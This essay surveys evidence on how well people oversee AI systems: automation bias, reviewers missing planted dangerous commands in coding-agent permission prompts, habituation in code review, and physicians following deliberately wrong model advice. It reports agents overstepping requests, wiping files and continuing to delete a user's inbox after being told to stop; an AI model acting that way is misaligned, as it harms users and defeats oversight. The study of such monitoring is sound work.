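*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss problems it leaves out, even when other evidence suggests the advice is wrong or incomplete. In one simulator experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. *Complacency* is the related habit of watching a system less closely because it has been working well. In an air traffic simulation, controllers had a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When it missed one, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they had handled the traffic manually.

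Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mostly when people have other work to do at the same time. It affects experts as well as beginners, and training doesn't easily cure it. It is worse when a system's reliability is constant than when it varies, which is a problem because buyers want constant reliability. Relying on the system isn't irrational, however. If a shop clerk worked out every refund from scratch and ignored an AI agent that is right 98% of the time, the shop would have little reason to own the agent.

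People who monitor a system also gradually lose the knowledge they need to intervene. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may lose the skill to run it. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The same could happen at the shop if its present clerk, who may have processed refunds herself for years, is succeeded by someone who has only ever approved them.

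People overseeing a system need to know its current state as well as how to do their job. Operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies automation, calls this kind of understanding *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, grasping what it means and anticipating what comes next. In *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) applies the idea to AI and warns that people who are out of the loop can't effectively make up for an AI system's limits. If an alarm calls the clerk in at the 40th step of an agent's task, she doesn't have 15 minutes to catch up on the first 39.

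Bainbridge's more serious irony is that a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the person, and then asks the person to check the machine. If the machine weighs more information than the person can, and does it faster, the person can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is less of a problem for a clerk checking refunds, who can know the rules, than for a reviewer checking a computer program they could not have written. Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved three and a half decades later (Strauch, 2017).

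### What happens as the model improves

In the earlier example of the improved agent, with only 20 bad refunds in 10,000, the clerk kept her old habits and so created more errors than she stopped. The evidence on rare targets suggests that her habits would change. Suppose she raises her threshold as described above, so that she catches half of the bad refunds and flags 1% of the valid ones. She then misses 10 bad refunds and flags about 100 valid ones. If she still refuses one in ten of the valid refunds she flags, she turns away 10 customers. The total is 20 errors, the same as without her.

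By that count, the shift in the clerk's threshold is an improvement. Evans and colleagues similarly say that in everyday life it is usually wise to be slow to report something very unlikely. But the shift is wrong where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. The clerk's catch rate has also fallen from 75% to 50% without anyone deciding that it should. She now stops 10 bad refunds a month instead of 150, so she and her manager have much less evidence of whether she is paying attention.

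The shop is still better off in one respect than it was with the old agent, because 10 bad refunds now get past the clerk each month, down from 50. Switching to a better model can easily make the system safer even if the reviewer becomes less attentive, provided the remaining errors are no more harmful than the old ones.

The errors may, however, be harder to see. If the agent's developers remove the obvious errors first, those left will resemble the faint letters that people missed twice, and a second look by the same clerk will help less. This is an inference from experiments with letters, x-rays and luggage. In none of them did people review an AI agent's work, and reading a refund differs from searching a picture. But the inference is consistent with what Bainbridge called "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training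 their operators.

### Putting a probability on a person

Nuclear engineers quantify these influences because a reactor's risk estimate has to include the chance that an operator makes an error. Their approach, human reliability analysis, gives each type of task a basic error probability and multiplies it by factors for the working conditions.

In SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, the basic probability of misdiagnosing a situation is 0.01. High stress multiplies it by 2, little training or experience by 10, and barely enough time by another 10. A stressed operator with little training therefore has an error probability of 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2. If time is short as well, the multiplication gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. The method has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors, in which 200 is the product of all the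 multipliers:

error probability = (0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × (200 − 1) + 1) ≈ 0.67

These figures look more exact than they are. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the same regulator covers a job much closer to the clerk's, in which one person checks another's routine work using written materials. It puts the probability that the checker misses an error at 0.1, with an uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction, which gives a range of 0.02 to 0.5. With 200 bad refunds a month, the shop should expect the clerk to miss between 4 and 100.

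Much of the handbook rests on expert judgement rather than counts of errors, and none of it comes from people reviewing AI. The method is better suited to comparing arrangements than to forecasting results. For example, it suggests that the shop would gain more from training a new clerk than from calming her down, but it can't predict which refund she will get wrong.

### Whether "human error" is the right name for it

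In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the assumption behind such calculations that a person is a component with a failure rate. They argue that engineers who assume this try to make people less variable through training, procedures, design and automation. But a procedure describes work as somebody imagined it beforehand, and real work always differs, so people have to adapt. If engineers removed the variation, they would also remove the adaptations that keep the system running.

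In one example, anaesthetists had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The equipment nominally worked as designed, but its default display didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, the staff used an elaborate routine to relabel and rearrange the display, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

The other example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and neither the pilots nor the airlines knew about new software that could push the nose down. Two aircraft crashed. Hollnagel and Dekker write that the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance", and recording their deaths as pilot error would leave out nearly all of what caused them.

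Reason agreed with much of this objection, though it might seem to target his categories of error. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts a "person approach", which concentrates on the unsafe acts of front-line staff, with a "system approach". One weakness of the person approach, Reason argued, is that it isolates those acts from their context. If the shop gives its clerk 500 refunds to clear before lunch, on a screen that shows only the amount and a large green button, whoever designed the job is largely responsible for her miss rate.

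The objection is persuasive about blame and design. Its stronger claim, that no system could function without human variability, is harder to assess, because Hollnagel and Dekker support it with cases but don't count how often improvisation helps or harms. Some variation also has no benefit. A volunteer who finds a clearly visible T on one showing and misses it on the next isn't adapting to anything. The shop's clerk should vary her methods when a strange case turns up, but give the same answer when she sees the same case twice.

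As a result, two premises of the argument for layered checks need revising. The second, that nobody can foresee which errors a reviewer will miss, still holds, but a catch rate applies only to a reviewer in a particular job, with a particular screen, workload and base rate. In the formula for the residual error rate, c and f can change whenever b does, so a shop that upgrades its agent has to measure its clerk's performance again.

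Under the third premise, all a check can do is lower the share of errors. A person can also handle cases that nobody designed a check for, such as a customer whose story matches no rule but deserves a phone call. A catch rate measured on ordinary refunds doesn't capture this ability, so the shop could lose it by replacing the clerk with software that has the same catch rate.

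## How often do people catch the mistakes of AI agents?

Measuring how many of an agent's mistakes people catch requires a complete list of those mistakes, including the ones the reviewer approved. Nobody has that list in ordinary use, but researchers can create one by planting the errors themselves, as they did with the mammograms.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large test of this kind. Until then, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, had by default shown a permission prompt asking for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

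Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

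Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate the shop's clerk would stop 27 of her 200 bad refunds instead of 150. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The circumstances of the study are a bigger concern. Anthropic was making the case for its own product when it published the figure. It was announcing that an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most of these prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. That probably made them less careful, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands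 the testers refused, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two numbers come from different people. People who click through prompts faster reach the 50th sooner, so they may be overrepresented among the late cases.

Rarity can't fully explain the low catch rate. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed 30% of the rare cancers added to their workload, whereas these testers missed 86% of the commands. The radiologists' job was to find cancer, while the testers were trying to code and the prompts interrupted them.

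People did much better in an experiment where supervising was their only task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants whose approval was needed for every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

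Several conditions helped the participants. Every prompt described the action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the whole study took about 11 minutes, which left little time to get into the habit of approving. The errors were also of a different kind. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate to about 68%.

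Neither figure is a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes. But given the 13.6% figure, a company that assumes its staff catch most dangerous commands ought to have measured how many they catch.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Companies more often know what share of requests people approve than what share of mistakes they catch. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they aren't reading them.

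The approval rate reflects how many refunds a clerk refuses, but not whether she refuses the right ones. The clerk in the original example refuses 150 bad refunds and 49 valid ones, so she approves 98% of the total. A perfect clerk would refuse all 200 bad refunds and no valid ones, and would also approve 98%. A clerk who refused 200 refunds at random would have the same approval rate, but would stop only about four bad ones.

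Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

This contrast is only suggestive, because users could produce both numbers while taking the same amount of care. If a plan contains 16 decisions and a user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users may also reject a plan only because they have thought of something better. The planted commands are much stronger evidence of inattention, because the right answer was known.

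The 97% also excludes requests that users have arranged not to see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes switching off the checks as one of two ways to avoid approval fatigue. The other is to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do but takes work to maintain. The people most inclined to approve everything may therefore no longer get many prompts, and so barely count toward the 97%.

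### Reviewing code that an agent has written

People might stay more careful when reviewing finished code than when approving commands, because reviewing code takes longer than the single click needed to approve a command, and software teams have well-established habits for code review.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

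When the researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. When they divided each reviewer's history into ten stages instead, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict, which partly explains why these rates are so far below 97%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Overall, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

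To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient about everyone's work, the team collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 points higher. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates would have risen. However, this comparison tracks reviewers as a group, not individually, and there were few human-written pull requests after June.

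The team tested two other explanations for the trend. Later pull requests might have been smaller and easier to approve, but their median size hardly changed. Or something might have changed for all reviewers at once, such as the release of better agents. To check this, the team used a statistical model that included both the date and the number of reviews a person had already done, and experience accounted for nearly all of the trend. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each reviewer's experience grows over time, which makes the effects of experience and date hard to separate.

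The remaining possibility is that the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the period. They still favour habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely.

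The number of comments is a poor measure of a reviewer's effort, because a comment usually records a problem. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will comment less, however closely she reads. The time from a pull request's opening to its review is also a poor measure. Its median rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that may be time in the queue. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed with experience, but it doesn't provide a catch rate. To calculate one, somebody would have to go back through the approved changes and count the defects.

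### Incidents in which review failed

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their file access. Of these, 158 described actual harm, such as a wiped drive or deleted personal documents. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to one.

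The researchers found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290. The model itself was a cause in 168, and the software that runs its commands in 218. (Many reports had more than one cause.)

Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for permission, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to make a decision. One such prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

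These reports can't provide a catch rate either, because people who refuse a bad command seldom report it publicly. They also don't show that asking for approval would have prevented the 80 cases. If those users had caught bad commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have stopped about 11 of them.

### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading every request as "exhausting". Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they wouldn't read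 anything and would just test the result.

About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they don't expect. This is sensible if they can recognise a risky request at a glance, but most of Anthropic's testers did not recognise a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. Those testers were different people in a different setting, but anyone who relies on this strategy still has to read enough of the routine requests to notice an unusual one.

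Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since people may approve because they are tired or running late. They cite an earlier approval rate of 93% in Claude Code; Anthropic now reports 97%. The rate may have risen because users became less careful or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands. A system that learned from these approvals alone couldn't distinguish between the two explanations, and might start approving similar requests on the user's behalf.

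In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers about both code review and permission decisions. Overall, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer's care with code is therefore a poor predictor of her care with actions. The two checks also cover different harms, because an agent can read a password or delete a file without leaving a trace in the code it hands over.

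Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. This doesn't show that warnings make people careless, because the sample was not representative and all the answers were self-reported. Developers who know about incidents may be more candid about their own habits. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that telling developers about incidents improves their reviews.

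### What makes a request easier to judge

More than half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the code agents write.

Making the request smaller isn't enough, however. Anthropic's testers did badly at reviewing single commands, which are about as small as requests can get. The command `python3 setup.py` is two words long, but nobody can judge it without opening the script. A plan may be easier to assess even if it is much longer, because it describes the work in terms closer to the user's goals, but it doesn't show errors in individual commands.

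A reviewer needs to know what an action will do, but approval prompts often show only the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks permission to build a program. The build command looks harmless, but one of the project's components is malicious, and building it copies the user's private login key and changes the computer's settings. A user could read the prompt carefully and still approve it.

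There is some evidence that visible effects help. Developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Careful code review as a whole showed no such link, which suggests that general conscientiousness doesn't explain the result. However, Wu and colleagues tested 76 combinations of review habit and action type, and only six showed a clear association. One of the six was in the wrong direction, since developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secrets without close review.

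Zhong and colleagues built a more direct remedy called YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files would change. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents, which could also inspect the changes, detected and undid the damage. In the other three, the harmful changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The user could still reject them, but the test doesn't show how often people would.

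How often the reviewer is asked probably matters too, though the evidence conflicts. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repetition wears people down. Two other groups in Yan's experiment received far fewer prompts. In one, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. In the other, participants first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

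| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The participants who answered every prompt did best, even though the other groups had fewer prompts, so the number of prompts was not all that mattered. Those who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most of the overreach still came to them for approval, and they approved two-thirds of it. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess.

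Participants in this comparison were not assigned to groups entirely at random, because Yan recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. The designs also differed in more than the number of prompts. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and fewer prompts may well help over a full working day. But the experiment provides no evidence that people examine a request more carefully just because they get fewer of them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so their impressions would not have shown which one protected them best.

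### Interrupting instead of approving

Many experienced users respond to the stream of prompts by no longer approving each action and watching the agent work instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

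The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent next stops. These experienced users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than neglect, since effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters but does not require approving every action.

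That is plausible, but some of the increase would happen even if nobody became more watchful. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise as slight. Experienced users are also not a random sample of new users, because people who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it.

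An interruption isn't necessarily a caught error, either. When Anthropic had its model classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Interruption counts have the same flaw as approval counts, because the right number depends on how many mistakes the agent makes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those users may have been watching just as closely and finding less to correct.

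A user who watches an agent, rather than approving each action in advance, can respond only after the agent has begun to act. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. Even an agent that stops immediately may not be able to recover what it has already deleted.

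## Do experts reviewing AI advice do better?

Anthropic's testers were trying to write code, and the permission prompts interrupted them. A doctor diagnosing a patient or a banker choosing a borrower should be more likely to notice a mistake, because judging the case is their job and they could do it without the AI. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who make decisions with AI recommendations. On average the advice helps people, but they often do worse with it than the AI would alone.

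### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper put different kinds of score on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

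People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Anyone deciding whether to add a reviewer to an AI system needs the second kind of comparison, since the first only shows that the AI is useful.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

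| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 cases wrong on both tasks. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors. In the hotel-review task, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

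By the same arithmetic as for the shop's clerk, a reviewer improves on the AI only if

b × c > (1 − b) × s

where b and c are the base rate and catch rate, as before, and s is the share of right answers she spoils. When the AI is wrong 27% of the time, she has to correct errors at 2.7 times the rate at which she spoils right answers. When it is wrong 2% of the time, like the shop's refund agent, she has to correct them at 49 times that rate. That is why the clerk's old habits created more errors than they prevented once the agent improved.

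There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the average. The benchmark is the higher of two measured scores, so chance slightly inflates it when the two are close, and a manager may not know beforehand which would be higher. Results also varied enormously across experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

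### What later work has found

Most of those systems were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for experiments with generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). When the team excluded eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

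The estimate of that loss comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments on working with generative AI. The others, nearly nine in ten, didn't test the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person improved on what the model would have produced unaided.

AI agents also did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong numbers. The researchers checked samples of the same size themselves, but they call this a sanity check and warn that models from different companies may make similar errors. The agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring, although the same team designed both analyses.

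The pattern is similar in medicine. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial recounted in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases either with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it.

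### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Such averages mix two different failures, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. To isolate the second, researchers have to plant the errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

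Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice included errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

A wrong recommendation probably lowers scores by more than the 11.6-point gap between the groups, since half of the flawed group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the whole gap came from the other three, where the flawed group would have scored about 23 points lower. Some physicians in that group also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

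The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help the physicians missed rather than harm from the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a separate simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

Warning physicians about the particular cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points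 higher than the rest, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The trial therefore tested a second automated check as well as a change in how physicians read advice, and it can't separate their effects. A physician who sees a red light next to a recommendation may just be following the rating, without thinking any harder. That could still work well, but it would depend on the ratings being accurate.

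### What experience and training change

All the physicians in both trials had taken AI training, so the trials show that training doesn't eliminate the problem. They don't measure how much effect training has, which would require an untrained comparison group.

The evidence on experience is better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

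The last column below is calculated by applying the published rates to those 40 mammograms, on which the supposed AI was right 70% of the time.

| Radiologists | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Implied accuracy on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

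When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. When the advice was right, all three groups were about equally accurate, and each departed from it in nearly one rating in five. Because of those departures, even the most experienced group was barely more accurate than the supposed AI would have been alone. At the same rates, they would have been less accurate than any AI that was right more than 72% of the time.

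Those rates probably wouldn't stay the same with a better AI, and real products are seldom wrong on 30% of cases. The calculation also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. But the same radiologists in the table trusted the AI too much on some images and too little on others, so a single measure of "trust" is not much use.

Experience may also have a drawback that this study didn't find. Medical Economics reports that *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, appears in roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. Whether overriding the advice helps patients depends on how often the AI is wrong.

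It is less clear that explanations help reviewers. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answer, but the team treats this result as exploratory, and average performance can improve without people catching more errors. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a misleading answer often kept their original diagnosis or moved to a worse one, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The study's estimates are extremely imprecise, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

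### When the advice is unfair

A planted misdiagnosis is an error in one identifiable case, whereas unfair treatment may be visible only as a pattern across many cases. An employer may have good reasons for choosing a man over a woman once, but such reasons are less likely to explain why an AI recommends men in nearly every close comparison. A reviewer who sees one pair of applicants at a time would struggle to notice that pattern.

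The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested such reviewers on a large scale in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate a loan, they received a sum of money that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train a "fair" kind of AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic" kind, which took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

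The team then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and assigned each to work alone, with the fair AI, or with the generic AI. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to treat applicants unfairly.

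Even so, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI's unfair treatment of applicants. The fair AI reduced unfair treatment by gender but not by nationality, since people could still override it, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

The professionals gave the AI's advice little weight. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed it in 55% of cases, and tossing a coin to choose between the two applicants would have matched it in half. An early account from the EU Policy Lab (2024) said they "largely ignored AI advice". But they gave unfair advice no less weight than fair advice, so their oversight was an inadequate safeguard. To correct an unfair AI, they would have had to reject its advice selectively, in the pairs where gender or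 nationality had changed its recommendation.

The design may have made this harder. In the researchers' own tests, the generic AI was the more accurate of the two at predicting performance, and the professionals earned more if they chose high performers, so their pay may have encouraged them to follow it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance, along with data on their own past decisions. Such data could reveal a pattern that no single decision shows, such as choosing men in ten pairs out of 12.

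Other experiments have found that AI advice has a stronger influence. In a University of Washington laboratory study, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview after seeing simulated AI recommendations, some of them severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen among the evidence that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and unfair treatment. The Joint Research Centre's result on nationality is consistent with that finding, because the unfairness came from the overseers and persisted after a switch to the fairer AI.

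### Whether experts lose the skill to check

Nearly all of these experiments last an hour or two, and the participants learned their profession without AI. Bainbridge worried about the effects of supervising a machine for years. If routine use erodes a doctor's skill, she may go from improving on the AI's answers to making them worse, even if the AI stays the same.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel during which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. According to Medical Economics, the study found that endoscopists exposed to AI assistance became less proficient.

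The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the decline. Researchers who compare doctors' unaided work before and after a hospital adopts AI are also comparing different patients, and perhaps different workloads. If doctors choose when to use the AI, the cases they handle without it may not be typical. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all unaided on the same cases.

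Even a real decline could have more than one cause. A doctor may have lost the ability to recognise a growth, or she may have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths and search less actively when it doesn't. Practice might restore the habit of searching much faster than it could rebuild a lost skill. A study of experienced doctors can't test Bainbridge's concern that the next generation may never acquire the skill.

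### What experts know that the model doesn't

The case for human review is strongest when reviewers have skill or information that the model lacks. In the bird experiment, the participants were better at the task than the AI. Reviewers can also have better information without being more skilled. For example, a doctor can notice that a patient is frightened or seems confused, and a social worker may have visited the home.

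The diagnostic trials remove this advantage because the physician and the model work from the same written case. The trials may therefore understate what a doctor adds at the bedside. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, says that child welfare experts in the UK corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, as one would expect if they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked. But the article doesn't name the study, and it also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds.

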